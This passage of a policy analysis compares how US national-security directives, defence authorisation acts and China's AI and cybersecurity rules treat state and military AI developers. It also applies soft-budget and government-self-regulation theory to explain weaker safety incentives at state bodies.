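On 5 June 2026, President Trump applied a similar approach to all national security agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He immediately rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", without specifying which guidance, and gave officials 90 or 120 days to write most of the replacements. Even if they met every deadline, the old framework would lapse about three months before the new one was ready.

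NSPM-11 keeps some safety requirements in general terms. Agencies must test their AI and ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what civilian laws mean by preventing loss of control. He also defined "AI incident response", but no published order requires anyone to report or investigate an incident, though a classified annex may do so.

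Another requirement could make accidents harder to contain. Agencies must make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change a system that the armed forces depend on. The purpose is to stop a supplier from cutting off soldiers in wartime. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault in its model also needs the government's approval before it can withdraw or repair the military copy.

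The replacements that matter most for safety are these:

| Document | Who must write it | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary | 3 September |
| Policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September |
| Joint strategy on AI risk, with basic security practices | Intelligence director, defence secretary and NSA director | 3 October |
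| Standard methods for testing AI | Defence secretary, through the NSA director, and the intelligence director | 3 October |

No revised directive seems to have become public by early December 2026. Progress on the rest is hard to follow from outside. For example, officials have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", so they could finish the work on time without the public knowing.

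The policy for national security systems is the closest successor to the 2024 framework. These are the government computer systems used for intelligence, military and related work, which federal law governs separately. Trump asked the policy's writers to stay as close as possible to the rules for ordinary federal systems, "to the extent appropriate". Those rules, in a 2025 budget office memorandum called M-25-21, require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess its effects. If the writers adopt them, intelligence agencies could end up with procedures much like the ones they lost. However, NSPM-11 does not require the writers to give reasons if they judge most of the rules inappropriate.

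Companies face stricter rules than the agencies in one respect. National security agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with any company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head who wants to keep such a company needs a waiver, which can last no longer than a year. The agency head must report the waiver in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The Pentagon's January strategy set no time limit on the Barrier Removal Board's waivers.

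### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, is the Pentagon's best-known internal rule on AI. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version that Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise, includes guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. Its central standard requires designers to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

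That does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a human might study the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Liang notes that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition.

The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces use it in operations. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The review is internal because all of these officials work for the Pentagon, but it does involve people outside the team that wants the weapon.

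It is uncertain how often they have done this. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon may have been building nothing that qualified, or officials may have put borderline weapons into categories that do not need a review. The department has rarely given outsiders enough information to tell. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

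Much therefore depends on definitions, which the revision could change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is now part of the weapon, and that the Pentagon should define it that way. Otherwise the senior review could cover a drone but not the program that chooses its targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller change. It warns that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy a weapon.

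NSPM-11 also requires the defence secretary to review the directive every year. The first version and the 2023 one were ten years apart, so annual reviews could help keep the directive up to date with the technology. They also give each defence secretary a regular opportunity to relax it.

### The argument over NSPM-11

The administration mainly argues that caution can also do harm. In the memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. He wrote that rivals had meanwhile built military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If he is right, a rule that delays a good system can also endanger soldiers and civilians, because the armed forces have to fight with a worse one.

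Trump also argued that public trust in the military comes from an unbroken chain of command that begins with elected leaders, and he made commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI within the law. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents clear lines of accountability as one of the memorandum's aims.

The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's passages on constitutional rights and civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change more neutrally as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

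Agencies still have to test their AI and obey the law, so EPIC's title overstates the case if it means that no limits remain. The criticism is stronger on the loss of specific bans. Trump's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", for instance, covers only what a law or a superior already forbids. The 2024 framework listed particular banned uses, so an auditor or a congressional committee could check a project against them.

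Accountability through the chain of command also has a practical weakness. Commanders can prevent a system's failures only if someone tells them how it fails. That information comes from tests and incident reports, but the January strategy gave testers a reason to hurry and did not require anyone to count incidents.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, identify strengths and gaps in the memorandum and recommend steps for Congress. Congress matters because neither the president's memorandum nor the Barrier Removal Board can waive a statute.

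### What Congress has fixed in law

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year. Because lawmakers regard it as a bill that must pass, they often attach other measures to it. The act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, by the count of Basumallik and colleagues, and many of them aim to speed up adoption. Four impose safeguards of some kind:

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Dates | Main limit |
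|---|---|---|---|
| 1513 | Write security standards for AI and apply them to contractors | Progress report by 16 June 2026 | Officials must weigh security against the cost of slowing AI down |
| 1533 | Write a standard framework and assess major AI systems with it | Framework by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 | Covers only operational systems with at least 500 users a year |
| 1535 | Set up a committee on advanced AI | Report by 31 January 2027 | The committee has no staff or budget of its own |
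| 1061 | Tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of each waiver | Does not restrict the waivers themselves |

Section 1533 comes closest to the civilian duties of risk assessment and testing. A team under the Pentagon's AI office must write a framework that covers performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles, and must match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use. Congress set no minimum standard for systems to meet. Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly reasonable, since detailed statutory standards would soon be out of date, but they criticise vague terms such as "governance structures".

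The assessments are due two years after Congress passed the act, but Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. The Pentagon could therefore adopt and discard several generations of a model before it had to assess any of them.

The 500-user threshold matters more, because the number of people who operate a system is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The chatbots on GenAI.mil easily meet the threshold, but a targeting program used by fifty analysts would not, even if its mistakes killed people. The exclusion of systems used solely for research and testing leaves out the newest models while they are still in the laboratory, much as the EU's research exemptions do. Basumallik and colleagues warn that these exclusions may cover the most powerful systems and the uses that are hardest to monitor. The Pentagon may still apply its framework to such systems, but Section 1533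 does not clearly oblige it to.

Under Section 1535, senior officials must plan for far more capable AI, including artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Their report to Congress must include a strategy for keeping decisions under human control and preventing misuse. This is the only one of the four provisions that addresses the more extreme dangers covered by civilian laws. It requires little work, however. Their committee has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before the report is due, and busy members may leave the drafting to subordinates.

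By the end of June 2026, nothing public showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the 1 April deadline. The act doesn't require an announcement, so the lack of one isn't evidence of a failure. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on the committee. Basumallik and colleagues argue that sustained interest from even a few members of Congress could decide whether it does anything useful. The committee must disband at the end of 2027.

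Section 1513 concerns security and covers private contractors directly. The Pentagon must write standards against dangers such as insider threats, tampering and the poisoning of training data (adding false examples to corrupt a model), then put them into its purchasing rules or take similar action. A contractor whose classified model falls outside civilian law would then have binding security duties for that model, enforced by the Pentagon. How strict those duties are depends on how officials balance security against speed, and the January strategy suggests they are likely to favour speed.

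Section 1061 adds to two earlier reporting duties. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Section 1061 requires a notice of each waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can attach a classified annex. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that the section also concerns legal reviews of such weapons.

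The notices go to the committees that oversee defence, which have power over the Pentagon's budget and can call officials to explain themselves. They are therefore a more independent check than any office inside the department. However, they don't inspect weapons, and the Pentagon doesn't need their consent for a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon also need not tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond its original period. A temporary exception could therefore last for years.

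### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate's draft of the act for fiscal 2027 would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the draft on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. The committee's Republican majority accepted text on autonomous weapons that comes mostly from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

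The draft would write the senior review into law and add technical requirements. Operators would need to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two thirds, would have to check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy that adapts.

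The committee also wants a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would give the Pentagon something like the incident reporting that civilian laws require, though outsiders might not see the record. Another clause would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would restore, this time in law, a ban that Trump withdrew along with the 2024 framework. It would not stop the armed forces from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill.

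The draft endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it does not mention the directive's existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the reviews once they were required by law.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures for identifying the human commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Most of the detail would remain in the Pentagon's own directive, which the department can revise.

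MeriTalk reported that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A month later, Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). Unless Congress enacts something close to the Senate's text, the senior review of autonomous weapons will remain an internal rule that the defence secretary can narrow when he revises the directive.

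## China: rules for public services, the military and state-owned firms

China has no general AI law. Its economic planning agency announced in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. For now, regulators write separate rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The most important rules for large models are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The Measures do not mention ownership or military purpose, and they do not apply to a model that its developer keeps away from the public.

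### Services offered to the public

Article 2 of China's interim measures on generative AI services (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutes, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering the public such a service. The law firm Han Kun (2023) interprets this exclusion as covering research and internal applications.

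Under the Measures, a provincial laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it only to design new chemicals does not have to register the model or assess its security. Neither would a private company that kept the same model in-house but, as with the EU's research exemptions, a state laboratory is better placed to keep a model in-house indefinitely. The Measures cover a chatbot that a state-owned telephone company offers to subscribers, but not a model its engineers use to plan the network.

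The exclusion ends once a state body offers a service to the public. The registered developers examined in Qian's *China's AI Landscape* include universities, state media and government offices. One of them, a regional government's information centre in Guangxi, built a model to help coordinate Chinese and South-East Asian law. A body that only supplies technology to someone else's public service may have duties too. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide to China's AI rules by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), the rules on synthetic media cover technical suppliers as well as the companies that run the service.

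### What the Cybersecurity Law adds

The Cybersecurity Law covers most computer networks in mainland China, whoever owns them, so it can apply even when the AI model on a network hasn't been released. The current version, in force since 1 January 2026, is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Network operators must protect their data, which should include a model's weights, from theft and tampering. They must also report security incidents to the authorities. Anyone may report a danger to cybersecurity, and the department that receives the report must keep that person's identity secret.

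The chemistry laboratory would therefore still have some of the duties found in civilian safety rules elsewhere, mainly those on theft. The Cybersecurity Law does not require the laboratory to test whether its model could help someone make a poison. Lawmakers amended the law to add Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment" but gives developers no specific duty to do either. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) summarises the article as affirming state support for AI development.

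The penalties depend on whose network is at fault:

| Network | Who acts on a failure to protect it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Civilian regulators | Fine of RMB 10,000–50,000 at first, and up to RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) for the worst consequences |
| Critical infrastructure, which can include public telecoms | Civilian regulators | Fine of RMB 50,000–100,000 at first, with the same maximum |
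| State agency's government network | A higher-level or other relevant agency | Order to correct the fault and discipline for the staff responsible; no fine |
| Military network | Left to the Central Military Commission | Left to the Commission |

Article 72, the rule for state agencies, provides for disciplining officials, which could worry them more than a fine on their office would. But the agency's own superiors decide whether to impose discipline, and they may prefer to keep a failure quiet. State laboratories and state-owned companies are not necessarily "state agencies", so many of them probably face ordinary fines.

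### Military networks and data

Under Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law, the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, "shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks". Article 54 of the 2021 Data Security Law similarly leaves the Commission to write the rules for protecting military data, though it must base them on that law.

Neither clause mentions AI, but together they give the Commission control over the security of the networks on which the armed forces run AI models and the data used to train those models. The Interim Measures would not normally apply to military models anyway, because an army seldom offers them to the public. Neither clause requires the military to publish its rules or report on them to a civilian body. In the United States, Congress at least receives a notice when the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons.

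The Cybersecurity Law does not define a military network, so it is unclear whether the term includes a contractor's own computers when its engineers use them to build a targeting model for the army. If it does not, the contractor remains under the civilian law for network security, even though some of the data on those computers may be military.

Under Article 78, operators of networks that hold state secrets must follow the secrecy laws as well as the Cybersecurity Law. A civilian ministry's classified network therefore remains subject to civilian law, whereas the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

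### How state-owned firms register their models

State-owned firms that serve the public need the same approvals as private ones. Entries in the filing system show that state-owned firms and government offices file regularly, so state bodies are not exempt. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) could suggest otherwise, because it describes the system as applying to "private enterprises and companies".

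The duties fall on services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local developers, describes three procedures:

- For an algorithm filing, the provider submits a safety self-assessment and an account of how it meets its safety responsibilities, within ten working days of starting the service.
- For a model filing, the provider applies to the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application up to the CAC. The provider must also carry out a security assessment.
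- A developer whose app simply calls a model that someone else has filed registers the app locally.

By 31 October 2026, developers had completed 1,245 model filings and 955 local registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Providers must display the model's name and number where users can see them.

The CAC calls the procedure a filing, but in practice it seems closer to a licence. The distinction matters because a licensing system would let the government control which models go online, as ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains. Qian reports that developers must file public models before launch and that the process typically takes two to five months. Regulators can suspend a provider's service if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. A draft of the Measures also included fines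 and permanent termination, but regulators removed both, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Providers can still face fines under other laws.

Registration is a weak check on dangerous abilities, whoever owns the developer. According to Qian, the system is designed to monitor AI's effects on public discourse and social stability. It also records families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry even though R1 was a major advance in reasoning. So a state-owned firm could replace a model with a much more capable one without any visible change in the register.

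A national standard in force since November 2025 sets more detailed safety requirements for public services. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Whether the registers reveal favouritism

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 registered generative tools in April 2025 and traced about 834 of them, or 22 per cent, to bodies with ties to the state. Its broad definition included ministries' companies, state media, university firms and partly private companies in which a state fund or state-owned firm held shares. DeepSeek would probably now count under it, since China Mobile and China Telecom have invested in the company.

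Qian's data run to November 2025 and include five models from China Telecom, three from China Mobile and seven from the computing group Inspur. Private companies registered most of the models throughout the period. State bodies mostly built tools for narrow purposes, such as answering bank customers' questions.

These counts cannot show whether the CAC favours state-owned firms, because the registers list only successful applicants. The 22 per cent share could result from lenient treatment, or state bodies might have submitted 22 per cent of the applications and been treated like everyone else. A proper test would compare rejection rates and waiting times for similar models from state and private developers. Neither Trivium nor Qian makes that comparison.

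Comparing penalties for similar offences could provide a better test of whether regulators favour state-owned firms. According to Merits & Tree's bulletin, regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, but that total does not separate state-owned from private developers. Evidence from AI enforcement therefore does not yet establish favouritism or rule it out. Researchers have compared penalties by ownership in Chinese securities, pollution and workplace safety cases, where the records are much better.

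### Investor, customer and regulator

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China's government has too many interests in AI to regulate it strictly. The government invests in AI firms, supplies them with data, buys their products and sets industrial policy. Strict safety rules could reduce the value of its investments and delay the surveillance tools it wants to buy. Zhang adds that American limits on chip exports and a weak economy made the government even more reluctant to burden the industry in 2023.

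Her main evidence is how far the Interim Measures changed between the draft of April 2023 and the final text three months later. The draft required providers to ensure that AI-generated content was true and accurate, but under the final text they only have to take appropriate measures. Regulators also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that produced illegal content, and expressly excluded developers that do not serve the public. Zhang concludes that officials who wanted faster development prevailed over those who wanted tighter control. She warns that the resulting gaps in regulation could lead to accidents and even disasters.

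The changes fit her explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. The regulators may have dropped a requirement that no developer could meet, since nobody knew how to guarantee that a language model's output was true, although this doesn't explain the removal of the fines as easily.

Cheng (2025) partly supports Zhang's account. He argues that local governments steer AI firms mainly with money rather than coercion. Qian reports that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its maximum reward for filing a model from RMB 2 million to RMB 5 million between 2023 and 2025, and that dozens of cities offer similar payments. Officials who pay for registrations and cite the totals as proof of innovation have a reason to want applications to succeed, although the CAC makes the final decision on model filings. But Cheng also found that legal restrictions limit the data that government buyers share, and that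 firms often prefer other sources. Firms may therefore depend less on government data than Zhang implies.

Zhang's argument also predicts leniency towards the whole industry rather than towards state-owned firms in particular. The government may care as much about a successful private company as about one it owns, and it can take a stake in private companies too. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes how government-backed funds take "golden shares" in important subsidiaries of private technology companies. If she is right, comparing state-owned with private firms could miss this leniency, because both would receive it.

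Chinese regulators are much stricter about content. In 2018 they had the news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores for circulating inappropriate material. In 2023 Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the new rules took effect. The 2026 campaign removed more than six million pieces of illegal information. Under the Cybersecurity Law, an ordinary company that neglects basic security can initially be fined at most RMB 50,000, but one that fails to stop prohibited information from spreading can be fined up to RMB 500,000.

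Zhang accepts that content rules are strict and attributes them to the government's fear of losing control over public debate. Her argument is therefore best read as being about harms that do not threaten that control. A developer might face close scrutiny of its chatbot's political answers but very little scrutiny of the chatbot's ability to help with a cyberattack. Rules introduced since Zhang wrote weaken her claim somewhat. They include the national safety standard and separate measures on AI services that imitate human companions.

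The Communist Party chooses the heads of the largest state-owned companies and can promote, transfer or discipline them, a power it largely lacks over private firms. If party leaders made AI safety a condition of promotion, that could influence China Telecom's managers more than any fine under the Cybersecurity Law, since the maximum of RMB 10 million is trivial for a company of that size.

Whether this control makes models safer depends on what the party asks for. The agency that oversees the central government's companies has pressed them to develop AI. China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the agency helped guide the launch of AI Huanxin, a platform led by China Mobile that brings state-owned and private firms together to speed up the industry's growth. A manager whose career depends on that growth has little reason to delay a model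 for safety tests unless the party gives safety similar weight.

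## Economic and political theory of regulating state bodies

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint in 1979 and 1980 to explain how state firms behaved in socialist economies. These firms had formal budgets but faced no credible threat of bankruptcy, because officials covered their overspending with subsidies, credit or price supports. Under a hard constraint, a firm that keeps spending more than it earns has to close.

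Maskin and Xu's survey of later research, *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (2001), highlights two features of Kornai's account. Officials renegotiated a firm's financial plan after it had failed, and they had a close administrative relationship with the firm. A manager could therefore treat the budget as a starting point for negotiation. Much of the harm came from the expectation of a rescue, because a manager who counted on one had less reason to control costs, even in years when the firm didn't need it.

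The problem also occurs in market economies. Maskin and Xu cite the American rescues of savings and loan associations, which mainly financed house purchases, and of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. They think the problem is milder where many separate lenders provide the money, and much of the theory is about why.

### Why a funder pays twice

Suppose a ministry spends $10 million on a laboratory's new computer system, then learns that the system needs another $10 million and will be worth $14 million when finished. Stopping would lose the $10 million already spent, while finishing would lose only $6 million, because the ministry would have spent $20 million in total on a system worth $14 million. Finishing is the better choice at that point, even though the ministry should not have started the project.

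The ministry faces what economists call a commitment problem. It would do better if it could bind itself in advance to refuse the second payment, because laboratories would then not propose expensive projects. But the laboratory can work out that the ministry would gain by paying when the time comes, so it does not believe the threat to refuse.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin built a formal model of it in 1995. In the simplified version that Maskin and Xu present, a fast project needs one payment and a slow project needs two. Only fast projects are worth starting. The entrepreneur knows which kind a project is, but the bank finds out only after it has lent the money. Entrepreneurs gain privately from a finished project, for example in reputation, and lose from an abandoned one, so those with slow projects apply only if they expect a second payment. The bank will make that payment whenever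 finishing the project would lose less in total than stopping it, as in the ministry's case, where finishing loses $6 million and stopping loses $10 million.

Dividing the money among several lenders can solve the problem. If the first bank has no capital left, the entrepreneur has to ask another, which will want a share of the return. The first bank then has less to gain from supervising the project closely, and poor supervision lowers the project's expected value. If that value fell from $14 million to $9 million, no bank would spend $10 million to finish the project. Entrepreneurs who foresee this do not start slow projects. Maskin and Xu conclude that soft budgets come from concentrated funding, and that making state firms compete for customers would not be enough to harden their budgets.

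A government also has reasons to pay that a bank lacks. If the finished system were worth only $8 million, a bank would not pay the second $10 million, but the ministry would if it valued the jobs involved at $3 million. National security could have the same effect for an intelligence agency's project.

Dewatripont and Maskin's model explains which projects begin, but not how carefully managers run them. *The effect of soft budget constraints on access and quality* (Shen and Eggleston, 2009) adds managers' effort to a similar model of hospitals. In this model, managers work partly to lower the risk that their hospital will close, so they try less hard if the owners would keep a failing hospital open anyway. By the same reasoning, managers who expect the state to pay for an accident will take less care to prevent one.

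### From budgets to safety penalties

A simple inequality extends the idea to fines. An operator that is deciding whether to buy a safeguard will buy it if

c < p × e × (1 − s) × F

where:

- c is the cost of the safeguard;
- p is the chance that a regulator detects the violation if the operator goes without it;
- e is the chance of a penalty once the regulator has detected the violation;
- s is the share of the fine that the state refunds;
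- F is the fine.

The right-hand side is the fine the operator can expect to bear itself. Selective enforcement lowers e for favoured operators, and a soft budget constraint raises s. The table uses illustrative numbers, not estimates, with a safeguard that costs $8 million and a fine of $40 million.

| Operator | p | e | s | Expected fine borne ($ million) | Buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
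| Private firm | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 18 | Yes |
| State firm | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 5.6 | No |
| State firm with lenient enforcement but no refund | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 14 | Yes |
| State firm with a refund but normal enforcement | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7.2 | No |
| Exempt body | 0 | Any | Any | 0 | No |

With these numbers, the refund matters more than the leniency. Without a refund, the firm would buy the safeguard unless e fell to 0.4 or lower. A refund of about 56 per cent is enough to stop it from buying the safeguard under normal enforcement, and about 43 per cent is enough under lenient enforcement. Leniency would matter more if the safeguard were more expensive. If it cost $15 million, a firm with no refund would buy it under normal enforcement but not under lenient enforcement.

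A larger fine can make up for both problems. The state firm would buy the safeguard if the fine exceeded about $57 million. But no fine is large enough if the state refunds all of it. A larger fine also makes no difference to a formally exempt body, because p is zero when there is no legal violation for a regulator to detect.

Repealing the exemption might not be enough either. If the formerly exempt body then had the same lenient regulator and generous treasury as the state firm, it would expect to bear $5.6 million in fines and would still not buy the safeguard.

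The inequality leaves out every motive except avoiding fines. An exempt laboratory may still buy the safeguard because an accident would kill its own staff or because a minister orders it to. Penalties on individuals also work differently from fines on organisations, since a state cannot easily refund a lost promotion or a prison sentence.

### Why regulators go easy on other agencies

Wilson and Rachal (1977), in *Can the government regulate itself?*, pointed out that even an efficient and responsive agency can fail when its goal requires it to change another agency's behaviour. Public agencies have friends in legislatures, courts and interest groups, so they can seek an exemption fairly easily and with a good chance of success. Wilson and Rachal wrote that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and suggested that people who want more regulation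 might have to leave day-to-day management to private firms.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power producer owned by the US government, is the most often studied example. It resisted applying two environmental laws to its Tellico Dam and lost a series of disputes with officials and in court. Congress then exempted the dam. Wilson and Rachal expected public agencies to seek such exemptions much more readily than private companies.

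*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) developed these observations into a general theory, which starts with the cost of complying. A safety device costs public and private power stations the same, but a private firm can usually pass the expense on to customers, while the manager of a public station has to win political support for higher charges or a larger budget. If that effort were equivalent to spending $7 million, an $8 million safeguard would in effect cost $15 million. A public station facing lenient enforcement would not buy the safeguard even if it had to pay every fine in full.

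A public agency has less to lose than a private firm by breaking the law. A firm that is caught can lose customers and share value, and these losses sometimes exceed the fine. An agency has no shareholders and few direct competitors, and it is more likely to win an appeal to politicians or the courts. Konisky and Teodoro assume that agencies and firms face equal fines, so their argument does not depend on the state refunding an agency's fine.

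They apply the same kind of calculation to the regulator, which punishes a violation only if it would lose more by tolerating it. Suppose the regulator counts the public harm from a tolerated violation as a loss of 10 units, and imposing a penalty takes 5 units of staff time and legal work. If an appeal succeeds, the regulator loses all 15 units. The expected loss from punishing is 6 units for a private firm with a 10 per cent chance of winning an appeal and 11 units for an agency with a 60 per cent chance, so the regulator punishes only the firm. It treats the agency more leniently even though it is honest and cares equally about both violations.

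Regulators also have weaker threats against agencies than against private firms. They can sometimes close a private firm and expect a competitor to take its place, but as Konisky and Teodoro note, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to put the Navy out of business. A regulator may also need the agency's services. For example, a civilian AI regulator that relied on the National Security Agency's testers to examine classified models would find it awkward to punish the agency for its own failures.

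A fine on a state agency also takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and it may not hurt the agency if the legislature covers the agency's loss the following year.

In the United States, the law adds to these difficulties. Davies and Probst (2001), in *Regulating Government*, describe three obstacles that the EPA and state regulators faced when federal sites polluted:

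- The Justice Department, which acts as lawyer for most federal agencies, did not let one sue another. It argued that the president should settle disputes within the executive branch, although the Supreme Court had allowed such a suit in 1949.
- Sovereign immunity protected federal sites from some fines. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not agreed to let states fine the federal government for past violations of two major pollution laws.
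- Congress could block payment. In 1999 Senator Ted Stevens, angry about a penalty against an Army base in Alaska, added a clause to a spending bill that barred the Defense Department from paying environmental penalties without Congress's specific approval.

The ban on suits can also help the regulator, since a polluting agency cannot challenge an EPA order in court. Some officials told Davies and Probst that this made little difference in practice, because the EPA could not force an agency to obey.

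Sympathy may also make regulators more lenient toward other agencies. Few federal officials have worked in the private sector, and in several interviews officials referred to another agency as "we" or "us". Davies and Probst suspect that such attitudes matter but doubt that anyone could measure how much. They also stress that most relationships between agencies are probably cooperative. Fewer fines don't necessarily mean less safety, because a friendly regulator might still get a fault repaired through advice and persuasion.

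Konisky and Teodoro assume that the regulator knows whether each body has complied. That is harder to find out with AI than with pollution, especially when models are classified. Secrecy could therefore make the gap between state and private developers wider than their theory implies, because it lowers the chance of detection as well as the chance of a penalty.

### How state ownership could make systems safer

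A private company keeps the money it saves by cutting corners. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses this to explain when a government should run a service itself. Its premise is that no contract can specify everything that matters about quality. A prison contract can set the number of cells, but it can't describe the right response to every fight.

In their model, the person running the service can look for ways to cut costs, which usually lower quality, and for ways to improve quality. A private contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without approval unless the contract forbids it. A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change and receives only part of the benefit. The contractor therefore tries harder both to cut costs and to improve quality, but it cuts costs too far because it ignores the harm to quality.

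Suppose a defence ministry wants a model that helps analysts choose targets. The developer can save $3 million by testing it in fewer conditions, but the extra mistakes will do $7 million of harm to other people. If the contract does not specify the tests, a private developer gains $3 million by cutting them. Developers employed by the ministry would need permission from an official, who should refuse if he counts the harm. Hart and colleagues assume in their main model that savings always exceed the damage to quality, but they accept that the damage can be larger, for instance when a contractor fails to train prison guards. The harms that AI safety rules aim to prevent are often larger than the savings too.

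Hart and colleagues' conclusion depends on how well the official in charge represents the public. They first assume an official who does so perfectly, and only later consider corruption and patronage. An official who wants a targeting model in service quickly might approve shorter tests, whoever proposed them. Public managers also have less reason to invent better safety methods, because they receive only part of the benefit. The theory is most relevant to the choice between a government laboratory and a contractor. It offers less support for exempting a state-owned company that sells to the public and rewards its managers for profit, since those managers may have much the same incentives as private managers.

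A soft budget can also cover safety spending. In the inequality above, the state refunds part of the fine but none of the cost of the safeguard. If it covered 60 per cent of both, the state firm would pay only $3.2 million for the safeguard and would buy it to avoid an expected $5.6 million in fines. Refunding the same share of both does not change the firm's choice, so a soft budget weakens deterrence only if the state covers fines more readily than safety spending.

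Governments may well cover a state body's fines more readily than they fund its safety work. A manager has to ask for safety money in advance, when the danger is uncertain and other projects are competing for funds, while a fine arrives later as a debt that somebody has to pay. But a legislature that has just read about an accident may be eager to fund repairs and reluctant to pay a fine.

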